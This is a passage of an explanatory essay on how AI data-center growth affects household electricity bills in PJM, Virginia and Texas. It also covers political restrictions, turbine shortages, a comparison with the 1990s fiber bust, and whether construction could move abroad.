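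The wholesale price was almost $37 per megawatt-hour higher than in the same months of the previous year, so the $10.48 accounts for at most 28% of the increase. That amount covers only capacity payments, and data centers probably raised energy prices as well. Figures from Monitoring Analytics (2026) imply that energy made up about three-fifths of the increase in the first half of the year. Total demand grew by only 2.5%, so data centers are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

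Much of the capacity cost is for data centers that don't exist yet. Utility Dive reports that they accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction. Watten told Fortune (2026) that building for demand that never arrives could raise prices in a way that data centers hadn't before.

Evidence from Virginia suggests that data centers' effect on household electricity rates can change over time. In *What Dominion’s Residential Rates Would Have Been Without Data Centers* (2026), the consultancy E3 modeled 2023 rates without the previous five years of data center growth. Household rates were higher in 98% of more than 2,000 scenarios. In the middle case, data centers saved the average customer $2 a month. Serving the new data centers cost Dominion about $704 million, but the utility's rules assigned them $763 million of costs.

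E3's study follows a paper sponsored by the data center developer CloudHQ, but Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), similarly found in late 2024 that data centers were then paying the full cost of their service, according to VACo's *Comprehensive JLARC Study on Data Centers Highlights Positive Impacts to Virginia Economy*. JLARC also warned that more growth would probably raise other customers' costs. Its *Data Centers in Virginia* projects that the state's power demand would double within ten years if nothing held it back. That would add $14–37 to a Dominion customer's monthly bill by 2040, according to Axios' *Richmond's data center boom could raise your power bill* (2025).

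Starting in January 2027, Virginia will require 14-year contracts from some new large customers. The contracts should protect households from the cost of new local equipment, but Dominion will still have to buy more capacity from PJM at high prices, Utility Dive reports.

Texas has had more room to absorb new demand. In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) calculated which power plants would have run each hour without data centers. In their middle scenarios, data centers raised wholesale prices in the region that includes Northern Virginia by about $5 per megawatt-hour, or more than 10%. In Texas they added less than $1, probably because the state had built so much new supply.

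A statewide average can hide local shortages. Arshad describes a Cornell University study that estimated a wholesale price increase of nearly 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth in 2025. Wholesale power makes up 30–50% of a household bill, so that increase would raise the bill by roughly 5–8% if suppliers passed it on in full.

Future data-center growth could cost Texans much more. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled the effect of 38.9 GW of announced projects in 2030. Even with new plants and power lines, household costs in the model rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour from May through October, or $16 a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase, and transmission charges the rest.

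The increase fell to 0.92 cents when the model allowed new gas plants beside the data centers, and rose to 1.87 cents when data centers paid no share of transmission costs. The model also adds an average of 35.5 GW of new generation, which would be hard to finish by 2030 because gas turbines are sold out. The real increase could therefore be larger if all the data centers opened, though many probably won't.

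Data centers can lower household rates where there is spare capacity, the demand lasts and they pay at least the cost of serving them. They are more likely to raise rates where supply is tight and a market price applies to everyone's power, or where utilities build for customers who never come. Conditions in PJM now mostly favor higher rates.

### From bills to restrictions

Voters can turn against data centers even if something else is raising their bills. *Rising Electricity Rates* reports that the share of people who blamed data centers for higher electricity prices rose from 28% in summer 2025 to 53% a year later, but it argues that data centers aren't the main cause. If that is right, restricting data centers won't lower bills much, and voters may keep asking for more restrictions.

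It is less clear how much electricity bills affect votes. AI and data centers ranked last among five issues in an NBC News exit poll, while 89% of voters considered the cost of living important, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026). Some politicians have still lost elections over data centers. The president of Utah's Senate lost his primary in June after supporting a data center campus of up to 9 GW, but residents worried about water as well as the grid.

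The link from voters to new rules is stronger. Besides approving local limits, voters in Georgia gave Democrats a majority on the commission that sets Georgia Power's terms for data centers, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. The number of state bills on data centers and other large electricity users rose from 57 in 2024 to 445 by early November 2026, Morning Energy reports.

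The effect on construction looks modest so far. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that a new permit pause in Texas would delay about 3 GW if it lasted until September 2027, and that pauses continuing for another year would delay more than 10 GW. Slow construction already delays nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects in 2027 and 2028. Restrictions take time to have an effect because developers had 86 GW under construction in November, by Aterio's count in Dabbs, *The election's data center glitch*.

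### A simple model of the delay

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose companies want to add 20 GW every year, but each 10 GW they add leads governments to block 4 GW the next year:

this year's additions = 20 − 0.4 × last year's additions

Additions start at 20 GW, fall to 12, rise to 15.2, and settle near 14.3 GW (20 ÷ 1.4). If governments take two years to respond, additions take twice as long to settle at the same level.

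| Year | Additions with a one-year delay | Additions with a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 GW | 20 GW |
| 2 | 12 GW | 20 GW |
| 3 | 15.2 GW | 12 GW |
| 4 | 13.9 GW | 12 GW |
| 5 | 14.4 GW | 15.2 GW |
| 6 | 14.2 GW | 15.2 GW |
| 7 | 14.3 GW | 13.9 GW |

The longer delay could be worse for suppliers. After two years of 20 GW, a transformer maker might decide to build a factory just before demand falls by 40%.

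Making restrictions last longer would matter more than delaying them. If each 10 GW added blocked 4 GW in each of the next two years, annual additions would be 20, 12, 7.2 and 12.3 GW, and would eventually settle near 11.1 GW. Even a strong response doesn't have to stop growth. If companies' plans grew by 20% a year and the original one-year rule applied, additions would settle at 75% of those plans and also grow by 20% a year.

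Current evidence suggests a weaker response than the model assumes. Rystad's 3 GW of delayed capacity is about 2.3 GW for every 10 GW added in 2026, and Rystad expects most of it to open by the end of 2030. Longer pauses in several large states could make the response at least as strong as the model assumes.

### Loops that make the power shortage worse

PJM's shortage led directly to emergency measures. In January 2026, the White House and 13 governors backed a plan for $15 billion of new power plants, which data centers would pay for "whether they show up and use the power or not," according to Heatmap's *How Trump Made an Electricity Price Deal With Democrats*. Each new cap or special auction can make developers less sure what rules their plants will face, which may discourage them from building more.

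It is hard to show that uncertainty originally caused the shortage. Demand grew quickly, and *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026) found that constraints outside the market were slowing new supply. Clear rules won't let a developer build sooner if it can't get a turbine until 2032. The long-term payments in PJM's special procurement would also reduce uncertainty for some developers.

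Political risk may also make power plants more expensive to finance. Zeitlin reports in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* that shares in the Texas power producer Vistra fell 19% in the days after the November elections. AI shares were falling at the same time, so the elections can't explain the whole drop.

Slow grid connections also push companies toward building their own gas plants. Morning Energy cites an estimate that a 1 GW site with its own power can start in 30 months, compared with 72 on the grid. About half of the capacity planned in Texas would generate at least some of its own power, according to Rystad Energy. Stricter utility contracts may lead some developers to spend the money on their own plant instead. Eight of the ten contracts that Morning Energy compared charge for 70–90% of reserved power for 10–20 years.

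These plants can lengthen the wait for utilities that need the same turbines. SoftBank's order for its Ohio campus alone equals 6–7% of the capacity GE Vernova had under contract in the third quarter of 2026. But nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much AI companies have added to the wait, and many of these companies use engines or fuel cells instead of large turbines.

In Zhou and colleagues' model, gas plants beside data centers cut the increase in household costs by 44%, but they would also compete for turbines that utilities need. When these plants were 50% more expensive, the modeled grid added almost as much transmission as it did without them.

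### What the telecom fiber bust left behind

The US telecom industry had its own reinforcing loop in the late 1990s. Companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable because executives said internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing nearly 13-fold a year. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their products, which made demand look stronger. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko showed that traffic was actually doubling about once a year.

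Engineers also learned to send much more data through each fiber. By 2002, companies were using only a few percent of the long-distance fiber they had laid, and prices had collapsed. Global Crossing went bankrupt that January. WorldCom, which had also hidden its losses through accounting fraud, followed in July.

The cables remained useful after the investors lost their money. Singapore Technologies Telemedia later paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, which had listed $22.4 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy. Cheap fiber then helped carry traffic from online video and cloud computing.

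An AI bust would leave less behind per dollar spent than a fiber-optic bust, because about two-thirds of a data center's cost goes to short-lived chips and other hardware, while unused fiber can sit in the ground for decades at little cost. The buildings, substations and power plants would last, but their value would depend on location. A gas plant connected to the grid near Columbus could serve other customers, while an off-grid plant in West Texas might have none.

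The losses could also fall on different people. Telecom shareholders and lenders paid for most of the idle fiber. If data centers close early, households may have to pay for some of the idle power plants unless the data centers' contracts cover the cost.

There were also clear signs of too much fiber-optic cable by 2001. In late 2026, by contrast, chips are scarce and H100 rental prices have risen. Falling rental prices and empty data centers would be better evidence of a similar bust than lower share prices.

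### Whether construction moves abroad

Chris Taylor, who runs the battery developer GridStor, said in S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) that if data center growth gets shut off in the United States, "it's going somewhere else." Taylor sells to data centers and so has a stake in their growth, but a similar shift has happened in Southeast Asia. Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to early 2022, and capacity in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, grew from about 10 MW in 2021 to several hundred by 2024.

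Singapore is too small to offer a blocked developer another place to build, but a developer blocked in Texas can try dozens of other states, where it doesn't need a license to install advanced chips. Waiting out a pause of several months will also often be quicker than building a large site abroad.

Foreign sites have their own problems. Advanced chips bound for Malaysia now need a US export license. The Persian Gulf has cheap energy and willing investors, but Epoch AI warned in April that the war in Iran could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

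Large-scale relocation of data centers from the United States is therefore still conjecture. It would become more likely if many states banned large sites for years and other countries could offer both power and chips. Moving a data center abroad would take its demand off the American grid, but its owner would still compete with American developers for chips and, if the new site needed a gas plant built, for turbines.
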